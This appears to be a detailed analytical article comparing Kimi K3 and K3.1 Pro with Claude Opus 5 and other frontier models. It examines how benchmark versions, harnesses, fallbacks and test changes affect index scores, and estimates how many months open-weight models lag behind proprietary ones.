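When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Opus 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which probably lowered Opus 5's score a little. Opus 4.8 scored 56 on version 4.1 of the index, five points less than Opus 5. If it had answered a tenth of the questions at its usual success rate, this fallback would have lowered Opus 5's score by about half a point. But without any fallback, each blocked question would count as a failure.

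Artificial Analysis did not report how often the fallback was used for Opus 5. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, written for version 5, describes the effect of blocked questions on scores as "not material". But the rate can be high on some kinds of task. When Moonshot tested Fable 5, the fallback took over on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, and on 13 of the 80 tasks in Moonshot's own coding test, which includes security work. Fable 5's filters may be stricter than Opus 5's.

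The harness can affect scores as much as the fallback does. On Terminal-Bench, K3 scored 85.0% in Artificial Analysis' run and 88.3% in Moonshot's, which used Kimi Code, the company's own agent software. The difference equals half an index point and would have cut Opus 5's lead on the test from four points to less than one. Opus 5 might also have scored higher in its maker's software, so the common set-up is the fairer comparison, although most developers don't use either model that way.

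K3's July results apply to Moonshot's own service. Customers who use another host, or run the weights themselves, may get less accurate answers if the model is set up poorly. Artificial Analysis considered this problem serious enough that on 4 August it launched a separate index measuring how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

K3's performance may also depend on whether software keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history. Moonshot trained K3 with that reasoning included, and tells developers to send it back with each new message. Much existing agent software was built to keep only the visible answers, which could make K3 perform worse than it did in testing. Anthropic runs or licenses every service that offers Opus 5, so its customers face less variation of this kind.

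### Moonshot's own table

Moonshot's model card compares K3 with five rival models on more than 40 tests. It doesn't include Opus 5 because Moonshot collected the outside scores on 23 July, the day before Opus 5 came out. Fable 5 is the closest substitute.

Excluding vision tests, K3 and Fable 5 both have scores on 33 tests. Fable 5 did better on 20 and K3 on 13. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 33 of 35 tests, losing only on Humanity's Last Exam and OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about scanned documents. Many of these wins were narrow, which is why K3 is only one point ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 4.1 of the index.

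A developer's own table deserves some suspicion because the developer picks the tests and runs many of them. Moonshot took the K3 scores for ten of the 33 tests from outside organisations. K3 beat Fable 5 on three of those ten (30%) and on ten of the other 23 (43%). The difference is in the direction we would expect if Moonshot's own runs favoured K3, but there are too few tests to show that they did.

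Fable 5's fallback also helped K3 on some tests. K3 won SWE-Marathon by 42.0 to 35.0, but over a third of Fable 5's tasks fell back on that test. K3 also won Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 ran below max effort and had 40% of its tasks marked as downgraded. Moonshot disclosed both problems in its footnotes.

The choice of measure can make every model look better. Moonshot reports that K3 passed 94.6% of the criteria on a set of legal tasks from Harvey, a legal software company. Artificial Analysis' later version of the test counts a task only if the work meets every criterion and contains no serious fabrication. K3 scores 5.3% on that measure, which would matter more to a lawyer.

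The table is most useful for showing the pattern of wins and losses. Apart from SWE-Marathon, K3's largest leads over Fable 5 were in calling other software through defined interfaces (94.5 to 87.4 on MCPMark), banking support and reasoning over long documents. Fable 5's largest leads, apart from Humanity's Last Exam and the vision tests, were in operating a desktop computer (66.1 to 58.3 on OSWorld 2.0), reading scanned documents (69.9 to 63.3 on OfficeQA Pro) and software engineering (86.6 to 81.2 on FrontierSWE). K3 also falls behind on hard exam questions in the index. The table's scores for banking support and GDPval are not an independent check on the index, because Moonshot copied them from Artificial Analysis.

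### Votes on Arena

Arena, a public website, ranks models by human votes. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose the one they prefer. At launch, K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see and click on.

The result doesn't contradict the index, because the index has no test of this kind. Programs grade both of its coding tests, so a page that works but looks clumsy would lose no points. K3 may well be better at visible design than its index score suggests. But Opus 5 came out eight days later, so K3's lead at launch was over older rivals.

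### Near parity and clear leads

Opus 5 clearly leads Kimi K3 in two kinds of work. AI judges rate its office documents higher at max effort, and it answers more expert-level questions correctly. Both leads are too large to be due to chance, and Moonshot's own figures also show the Claude models ahead.

The two models are nearly even on terminal work. Opus 5 solves a handful more tasks, but K3 makes up most of that difference when it runs in its own harness. The models are about equally prone to guess when they don't know a fact. For customer support and long documents, the scores of other Claude models suggest that K3 is level with Opus 5 or slightly better, but this is only an inference without Opus 5's own results. Opus 5 plausibly leads in research physics, though that lead rests on three or four problems.

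This pattern suggests that the gap should vary with the user's field. Artificial Analysis' engineering index gives extra weight to expert questions and physics, where K3 is behind. On version 4.3.2 of that index, Opus 5 scored 54 and K3 scored 43, a gap of 11 points. In finance, strategy, law, healthcare and economics, the gap was seven or eight points. The engineering index also includes a harder version of Terminal-Bench, so some of the wider gap may come from a difference in coding ability that the August tests were too easy to reveal.

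## What later versions of the index did to the gap

In September, Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3 on the index grew from three points to seven, although neither model had changed. On version 5, released in late October, the lead was probably 12 points or more. The tests had become harder, and K3 did far worse than Opus 5 on one of the new ones, a public test of command-line work. The index also gave more weight to private tests, but that explains little of September's change.

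### Saturation and gaming

Artificial Analysis had two main reasons for changing the tests. Some were saturated, and it wanted to make the index harder to game.

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, as they did on GPQA Diamond. The last few questions on such a test may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. The problem was already familiar. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that in January the firm had dropped three tests that AI companies often cited in their marketing. It described tests as going out of date almost as fast as the models improved.

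Easy questions also make models look closer than they are. For version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis adopted a revised edition of CritPt, the physics test, and left out 30 of its 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. On the other 40, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both models could solve all 30 omitted problems, their scores on the full set would be 78% and 69%, a gap of nine points.

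Gaming means raising a model's score on a test without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. A developer can train a model on the test's published questions and answers, sometimes by accident when they appear in text collected from the internet. It can also drill the model on tasks that closely resemble the test, or tune the model's style to please the graders.

Private questions prevent only the first of these three, so they make a test harder to game but not impossible. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks from its own private office test, so developers know roughly what to practise. When the firm tests a model through the developer's service, the questions pass through the developer's computers.

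### The changes from version 4.2 to version 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis had been holding back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, until it released version 4.2 on 4 September. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests, AA-Briefcase (15% of the index) and GDP.pdf (10%). Tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the weight, up from 18% in version 4.1.

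GDP.pdf, from the company Surge AI, tests whether a model can answer professional questions from long documents. It has 100 public tasks based on 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. Scores are low because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2% and K3 scored 22.0%.

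Version 4.3 followed on 7 September, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. It replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which raised the private share to 45%.

AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications. An agent works in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce and must find the right commands itself. Each of the 657 private tasks has objectives to complete and guardrails, which are rules the agent must not break. The score for a task is the share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Artificial Analysis reported 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 66.7% for Grok 4.6 and 62.2% for the open-weight GLM-5.3. K3 scored 58.3%.

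Two patches in September changed how the firm rates office work. Version 4.3.1 brought in newer AI judges, and version 4.3.2 adopted a rating method that also estimates how reliable each judge is.

Version 5, released on 27 October, made the largest changes. It removed GDPval, SciCode and AA-LCR, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions. It also added two tests, each with 15% of the weight. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, has 132 private coding tasks and measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 public tasks in which an agent carries out scientific research at the command line. After these changes, private tests made up 60% of the index. Version 5.0.1, released in November, only corrected the grading of the physics test, according to Artificial Analysis's version history.

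### The scores within each version

The table gives scores at max effort where a model's developer offers that setting. K3.1 Pro appears as the best open-weight model from October, although Moonshot did not release its weights until November.

| Version | Start | Best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Kimi K3, 60 | 60 | 63 | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
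| 4.2 | 4 September | Kimi K3, no figure | no figure | no figure | Claude Fable 5.1, no figure |
| 4.3 | 7 September | GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, at least 42 | at least 42 | 51 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| 4.3.2 | September | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 44 | 51 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | 27 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | about 28–32 (estimate) | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The announcement of version 4.2 ranked companies but didn't give scores in writing. Moonshot came fifth, one place ahead of Z.ai, so K3 was still the best open-weight model. Three days later, the announcement of version 4.3 named GLM-5.3 and K3 as the two leading open-weight models, again without their scores. GLM-5.3-Flash came third with 42, so both must have scored at least 42.

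Artificial Analysis has published a score of 44 for both K3 and Opus 5, but the scores come from different versions of the index, so they do not show a tie. Its page on Opus 5 names version 5.0.1. The German edition of its page on K3, *Kimi K3 (Max)*, names no version, but it lists an edition of AA-Briefcase that was introduced with version 4.3.2 and does not list FrontierCode, which version 5 requires.

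K3's results on the individual tests add up to 43.5 with the weights of version 4.3.2 and to about 30 with those of version 5. K3's 44 is therefore a version 4.3.2 score and should be compared with Opus 5's 51. Opus 5's 44 is a version 5 score and should be compared with the roughly 30 that K3 would get on that version.

That lower score is an estimate, because Artificial Analysis lists a version 5 total for K3 only at low effort. It gives max-effort results for tests that make up 70% of version 5, and these contribute 20.7 points. The other 30% is FrontierCode and the new edition of AA-Omniscience. Adding K3's low-effort results on those two would bring its total to about 28. If K3 instead matched its July results on AA-Omniscience and scored 28% on FrontierCode, the best result of any open-weight model in October, its total would be about 32. GLM-5.3, which tied with K3 in August, scored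 32 on version 5, so an estimate of 28 to 32 is plausible. That range puts K3 between 12 and 16 points behind Opus 5.

### K3 on a private test of office work

If K3's August score had depended on familiarity with public tests, AA-Briefcase should have revealed that, because Artificial Analysis built the test itself and keeps the tasks private.

The test has 91 tasks in four scenarios, each simulating a business project that lasts several weeks. The agent receives a folder of realistic material, such as emails, chat logs, interview transcripts, board papers and spreadsheets, and must produce finished files. It has up to 500 turns and no internet access. Every task is a separate run. Where a task builds on earlier work, every model gets the same standard version of that work, so an early mistake doesn't affect later tasks.

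AI judges check each file against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, then compare pairs of submissions on the quality of their analysis and, separately, on presentation. The firm turns the pass rates into ratings by treating them as matches between models, and combines all three measures into one Elo rating. It converts that rating to index points with the same formula it uses for GDPval, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

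On 21 July, Artificial Analysis reported that K3 had the second-highest rating so far.

| Model | AA-Briefcase rating, 21 July |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,574 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,543 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,501 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,388 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,347 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 816 |

K3 met 51% of the pass-or-fail criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and about 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its analysis was rated 1,754, about the same as Fable 5's 1,744. Its presentation was weaker and rated below Opus 4.8's.

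The improvement over Kimi K2.6 is especially hard to explain by gaming. With a lead of 727 Elo points, K3 would be expected to win about 98% of comparisons with K2.6, on tasks that Moonshot had neither published nor seen in any public source. Moonshot may have trained K3 on similar office tasks, but training that makes a model better at unfamiliar office work gives it a real skill.

Opus 5 came out three days later, and Artificial Analysis rated it at 1,720 on the test whose questions developers could not see, 177 points above K3. On GDPval, the public test of office work, Opus 5 led K3 by 193 points. The two tests measure similar skills, and Opus 5's lead was about the same on both. This is good evidence that K3's GDPval score was not inflated, or at least no more inflated than Opus 5's.

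### The effect of Terminal-Bench 4.0

The next table shows how much each test contributed to Opus 5's lead over K3 in August and on version 4.3.2. It includes only tests with scores for both models. Both columns use the same office ratings and the same two science scores, so only the weights differ. For Terminal-Bench, both the weight and the test changed.

| Test | Private questions or answers | Lead on 4.1.1, in index points | Lead on 4.3.2, in index points |
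|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | no | 0.64 | 3.64 |
| AA-Briefcase | yes | not in the index | 1.33 |
| GDPval-AA | no | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | no | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| CritPt | yes | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | yes | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 3.9 | 7.3 |

Terminal-Bench accounts for three of the four points by which the gap grew. On the old edition, Opus 5 solved 89% of the tasks and K3 solved 85%. On the new one, Opus 5 solved 49.0% and K3 solved 12.6%. The test would have widened the gap even more if its weight in the index had not fallen from 16% to 10%.

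Private tests contributed much less to the gap. In version 4.3.2, the private and public tests in the table each make up 30% of the index. Opus 5 gained 1.9 points on the private tests and 5.4 on the public ones. Even without Terminal-Bench, its average lead over Kimi K3 was slightly larger on the public tests.

The order of events also suggests that most of the increase came with version 4.3, three days after version 4.2. Version 4.2 more than doubled the weight of private tests but kept the old Terminal-Bench. Under version 4.2's weights, the leads in the table add up to 4.1 points, hardly more than in August. GDP.pdf could have added only 0.4 index points, because Fable 5.1 beat K3 on it by just four percentage points.

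### Harder tests, different skills and newer models

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models can widen because harder tests spread the scores out, because new tests measure different skills, or because better proprietary models are released. Comparing the same two models across versions removes the third cause. Opus 5's lead over K3 grew by four points between August and version 4.3.2. Over the same period, the best proprietary model's lead over K3 grew by six points, from three to nine, because Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were released and scored 53. By this count, the new tests account for four of the six points and the new models for two, though rounding could shift either figure by a point or so.

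It is harder to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of different skills. One rough method uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On the old Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's odds were 89 to 11 and K3's were 85 to 15, so Opus 5's were about 1.4 times as high. If the new edition were simply harder for both models to the same degree, that ratio should stay about the same. Opus 5's 49% would then correspond to about 40% for K3:

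0.49 / 0.51 = 0.96
0.96 / 1.43 = 0.67
0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.40

K3 scored 12.6%. By this estimate, difficulty alone explains about nine of the 36 points between the models, and something specific to K3 explains the rest. The starting point is uncertain, because four percentage points on the old test is only three or four tasks. But even if K3's true level on the old test had been 80%, the method would predict 32% on the new one.

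The new edition covers a wider range of work, including hardware, media and security, so K3 may lack some of the skills it requires. The change of harness is another possible cause. The firm ran the old edition in Terminus 2 and the new one in mini-swe-agent, and a harness that leaves out K3's earlier reasoning could hurt it more than other models. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

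Moonshot fixed K3's low score within three months, whatever its cause. K3.1 Pro, which Franzen describes as a further-trained version of K3, scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model in the version 5 announcement. K3's low score was therefore not due to its size or design.

### K3.1 Pro on two versions

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a score of 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, 11 points above K3. About half of that gain came from Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by three points but was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders in early September. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before.

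Four days later, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5. The firm used these scores to state that the open-weight gap had widened from 3 points to 12. The 3 points are the October gap between these two models, not the August gap between K3 and Opus 5, which was also 3 points. Newer models did not contribute to the change, because the firm compared the same two models both times.

Version 5 generally spreads scores out. Opus 5.5 led Opus 5 by seven points on version 4.3.2 and by 14 on version 5. The difference between the low and max settings grew from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If version 5 multiplies every difference by 1.5 to 2, K3's deficit against Opus 5 should have grown from seven points to between 10 and 14. The estimate of 12 to 16 overlaps with that range, so stretching may explain most of the change for the older pair.

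It doesn't explain K3.1 Pro's result. The model's three-point deficit should have grown to five or six points, but it grew to 12. Four tests account for almost all of that.

| Test | Private questions or answers | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | no | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
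| CritPt v2, hard subset | yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Three of these cover science or expert knowledge, where K3 was already weaker than Opus 5 in August. Version 5 added more of this work and removed the long-document test, on which K3 had beaten earlier Claude models. The change in the skills tested therefore probably lowered K3.1 Pro's score by several points, in addition to the effect of the stretching.

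K3.1 Pro gives more reason to suspect gaming than K3 does. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that had been in the index for more than six weeks when the model launched. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer test of the same type, it scored about half of GPT-6 Astra's leading 63%. Training heavily for the older test would produce this pattern, but so would training for ordinary software work rather than research. K3.1 Pro also did badly on HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from a public exam, and this counts against the suspicion. More than half of Opus 5.5's lead in the table comes from the two public tests.

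### The position in early December

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places when version 5 came out. Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, only four points more than K3.1 Pro. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place.

In late October, the best models with downloadable weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which each scored 32. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller Anthropic model. Moonshot had promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and they are now on Hugging Face as *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Their release cut the gap from 26 points to about 12, although the models' abilities had not changed. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether it includes models whose developers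 have only promised to release the weights.

No other open-weight model has come close to K3.1 Pro since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Amazon's Ergo well behind it. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 20 on the index. On 4 December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

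## From points to months: has the gap narrowed?

K3 was three points behind in August, but open-weight models had already come that close to the top proprietary score three times between November 2025 and April 2026. Each time, a new proprietary model widened the gap again within two weeks. Measured in time, K3 was between five weeks and five months behind at its launch, depending mostly on which tests are included in the comparison.

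### The record in points

The table shows the gap at each main release. Only gaps from the same index version are comparable. The table dates K3 from its launch, although Moonshot released the weights 11 days later.

| Index version | Date | What changed | Best open-weight score | Best proprietary score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 4.0 | 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 67 | 68 | 1 |
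| before 4.0 | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | new index version | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| 4.0 | 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (open) | 47 | 51 | 4 |
| 4.0 | 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 47 | 53 | 6 |
| 4.0 | 11 February | GLM-5 (open) | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| 4.0 | 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | 50 | 57 | 7 |
| 4.0 | 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 57 | 3 |
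| 4.0 | 23 April | GPT-5.5 (closed) | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| 4.0 | 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | about 54 | 65 | about 11 |
| 4.1 | 16 June | new index version | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| 4.1 | 16 June | GLM-5.2 (open) | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| 4.1 | 16 July | Kimi K3 (weights promised) | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| 4.1 | 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 57 | 61 | 4 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | new index version | 60 | 63 | 3 |

The gap was smallest in the earliest comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) ranked Moonshot's model second, one point behind GPT-5. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 12 days later. By 25 November three proprietary models had scored 70 or more, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025).

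Version 4.0 shows the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 47. The firm's launch article, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), called the model "closer than ever to the frontier", although its predecessor had been one point behind on the older version of the index. Opus 4.6 came out nine days later. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) then named GLM-5 the new open-weight leader, and AI World's *GLM-5 is the top performer Open Source model* (2026) put it only three points behind Opus 4.6.

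That three-point gap lasted eight days, until Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reports the next three-point gap, with K2.6 at 54 and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each at 57. It lasted three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a launch score of 64.9, about 11 points ahead of K2.6. MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from early June, may have been slightly closer to Fable 5.

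"Narrowing" is a poor description of the first half of 2026. On version 4.0 of the index, the gap was four, three and three points right after three successive open-weight releases. It widened to six or seven points between releases, and to about 11 by June.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed is stronger over a longer period. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the gap with that of a year earlier, when the best open-weight model, an update of DeepSeek V3, scored 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35. The gap had fallen from 13 points to six. But the firm made this comparison a week after GPT-5.5 was released and ten days after K2.6. If it had made the comparison on 9 June, after the release of Fable 5, the gap would have fallen only from 13 points to about 11.

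The summer of 2026 is the best evidence that open-weight models were really catching up. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reported a gain of seven points over the previous open-weight leaders, and K3 added another six a month later. The best proprietary score rose by only one point between mid-June and late July. The gap then stayed at three or four points until about the end of August, much longer than after GLM-5 or K2.6. It widened again in September, when harder tests and newer proprietary models arrived.

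Counted strictly, K3 became an open-weight model only on 27 July, when Moonshot released its weights. Until then, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, nine points behind Fable 5 and, after 24 July, ten behind Opus 5. By this count, the gap on version 4.1 was never three points.

### Lag on the Intelligence Index

Points don't show how long a buyer of open-weight models must wait for a given level of ability. Lag does, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it for any open-weight model that sets a new open-weight record:

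lag = D − T

D is the open-weight model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high on the index.

K3 scored 57 on version 4.1. The first proprietary model to score at least 57 was Fable 5, released on 9 June, so K3's lag was 37 days at launch and 48 days when Moonshot released the weights. Opus 5 doesn't affect this lag because it came out after K3.

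Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 56, just below K3, in the figures The Decoder reported. If K3 had scored slightly lower, the lag would therefore have been much longer.

| If K3 had scored | First proprietary model at that level | Lag at launch | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (its actual score) | Fable 5, 9 June | 37 days | 48 days |
| 56 | Opus 4.8, 28 May | 49 days | 60 days |
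| 55 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 84 days | 95 days |
| 51 | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 133 days | 144 days |

If K3 had scored two points lower, its lag would have more than doubled. K3 beat Opus 4.8 by one point, which is within the margin of error for a difference between two models, so chance alone could have added 12 days to the lag. A higher score, up to 60, would have left the lag unchanged, while a 61 would have given K3 the highest score of any model and eliminated the lag.

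The jumps occur because companies release models only every few weeks. Fable 5 didn't just reach K3's level but passed it by three points, so the definition makes K3 look closer than it was. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, corrects for this by also counting from the nearest proprietary model below K3. The two counts give 1.22 and 1.61 months. An estimate between them assumes that progress from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 was steady. K3 was a quarter of the way from 56 to 60:

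49 − 0.25 × (49 − 37) = 46 days

That is about 1.5 months, and scaling01 gets 1.48. A fourth method fits one smooth curve to the record of American models and another to the record of Chinese ones, and finds a distance of 2.89 months between them. The curves depend less on when models happen to be released, but they react slowly if one side suddenly speeds up. Three of the four methods therefore suggest that 37 days is too low, and the fitted curves give more than double that.

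These figures all look backward, measuring how long ago the frontier was at K3's level. A forward-looking lag measures how long open-weight models take to match today's best model, and it can be very different. Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, was the first open-weight model to pass Opus 5 on the index, 91 days after Opus 5 came out. It also scored higher than Fable 5.1, and so presumably higher than the original Fable 5, which had been out for 136 days. K3's backward-looking lag was only 37 days, the time between Fable 5 passing a score of 57 and K3 reaching it.

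### A misleading starting point

By yaroslavvb's calculations, the lag of open-weight models had already fallen a long way before K3. The calculations cover 23 open-weight releases up to 17 June 2026, chosen from 324 models because each beat every earlier open-weight model. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months. K3's lag of 1.2 months would be the shortest yet.

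The gap has probably narrowed less than the starting figure of 9.8 months suggests. Version 4.1 of the index contains tests that almost every model from 2024 fails, so old models all score close to zero and their order is partly noise, as yaroslavvb warns. The 9.8-month figure comes from matching DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, but in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, DeepSeek V3 is well ahead, at 133.1 to 126.5. The first proprietary model to reach DeepSeek V3's level was o1-mini, which OpenAI released about three and a half months before DeepSeek V3.

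### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a statistical model that places many tests and many AI models on one scale. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which people answer different questions. Each AI model gets one number for its capability. Each test gets a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Together they predict a result:

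expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer searches for the set of numbers that best fits all the observed scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 157 should score 67%, and one with 162 should score 77%. On an easier test with a difficulty of 120, the same two models should score 98% and 99%. A weighted average would show a gap of ten points on the first test and one on the second. The ECI would show five points in both cases, because its formula accounts for scores being closer together on the easier test.

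The ECI has other advantages for measuring lag. It doesn't require anyone to choose weights, such as 20% for office work. Models don't all have to be scored on the same tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale. The scale also has no maximum, so progress doesn't appear to slow down when models get close to perfect scores on individual tests.

The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. K3 is unusually good at some kinds of work and weak at others, and the ECI treats that unevenness as error. The result also depends on which tests have scores for a given model, especially in its first weeks. scaling01 calculated an early score of 155.5 for K3. By 1 September, with more test results available, Epoch's figure was 157.3.

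### Epoch's estimates and K3's lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These averages suggest that the gap held steady or widened slightly in the same months when the Intelligence Index repeatedly showed a three-point difference.

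Neither estimate includes K3, but its lag can be calculated from the September scores. K3 scored 157.3, behind Opus 5 at 161.6 and Fable 5 at 162.5. The first proprietary model to score above K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before K3. The lag is 5.3 months if measured from GPT-5.3 Codex, the nearest frontier model below K3.

The trend line gives a similar estimate. The frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch's fitted line passed K3's score around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3 came out. At the same rate, the 4.3-point gap between K3 and Opus 5 equals nearly four months of progress.

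The uncertainty is still large. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the other models' scores held fixed, the lag would be 7.1 months at the lower end and 2.8 months at the upper end. K3's interval also overlaps slightly with Opus 5's, which starts at 158.9.

The 4.4-month lag also depends heavily on a single product, GPT-5.4 Pro, which is a stronger version of GPT-5.4. The ordinary GPT-5.4 scored lower than K3, so without the Pro version, the first model above K3 would be GPT-5.5 and the lag would drop to 2.8 months. The trend line is therefore more reliable, and five months is a better single estimate than 4.4.

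To test whether the gap narrowed, the table applies the D − T definition to the same September scores for Moonshot's main models and GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | ECI | First proprietary model at that level | Lag at launch | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 6.7 months | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months | 6.9 |
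| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.2 |

Each of these Kimi models was fewer months behind the frontier than the last. The gap in points, however, was wider for K2.5 and K2.6 than for K2 Thinking, and K3 reversed most, but not all, of that increase. The gap could shrink in months while growing in points because the best score rose faster in 2026. It rose by about three points between April and October 2025, and by about four in half that time between early March and early June 2026.

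The newsletter writer thezvi made this point in July in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. That was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". The shorter wait matters most to people who want to run a certain level of ability on their own hardware. Anyone choosing between the best open-weight and proprietary models on a given day has more reason to care about the difference in ability, which was no smaller for K3 than for K2 Thinking.

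The lags in the table are all longer than Epoch's averages of three and four months. The averages use older scores, and Epoch must also have matched models differently, because its May scores give lags of five months or more under the D − T definition. The two sets of figures therefore can't be combined into one trend. Epoch's later work covers particular skills. Its overview page, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months for interpreting photos of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months for cyber ability.

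### Seventeen tests, one at a time

An analysis from a few months before K3's release compared models on 17 individual tests instead of using a composite score. It found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions. It also found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since.

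The method measures the time from when a proprietary model first passes a mark on a test to when an open-weight model passes the same mark. The marks are usually five percentage points apart. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several marks in September 2024, and R1 passed some of them 4.3 months later. Each crossing counts as one measurement, dated to the open-weight model's release, but repeats of the same pair of models on the same test count only once. The 17 tests produced about 110 measurements.

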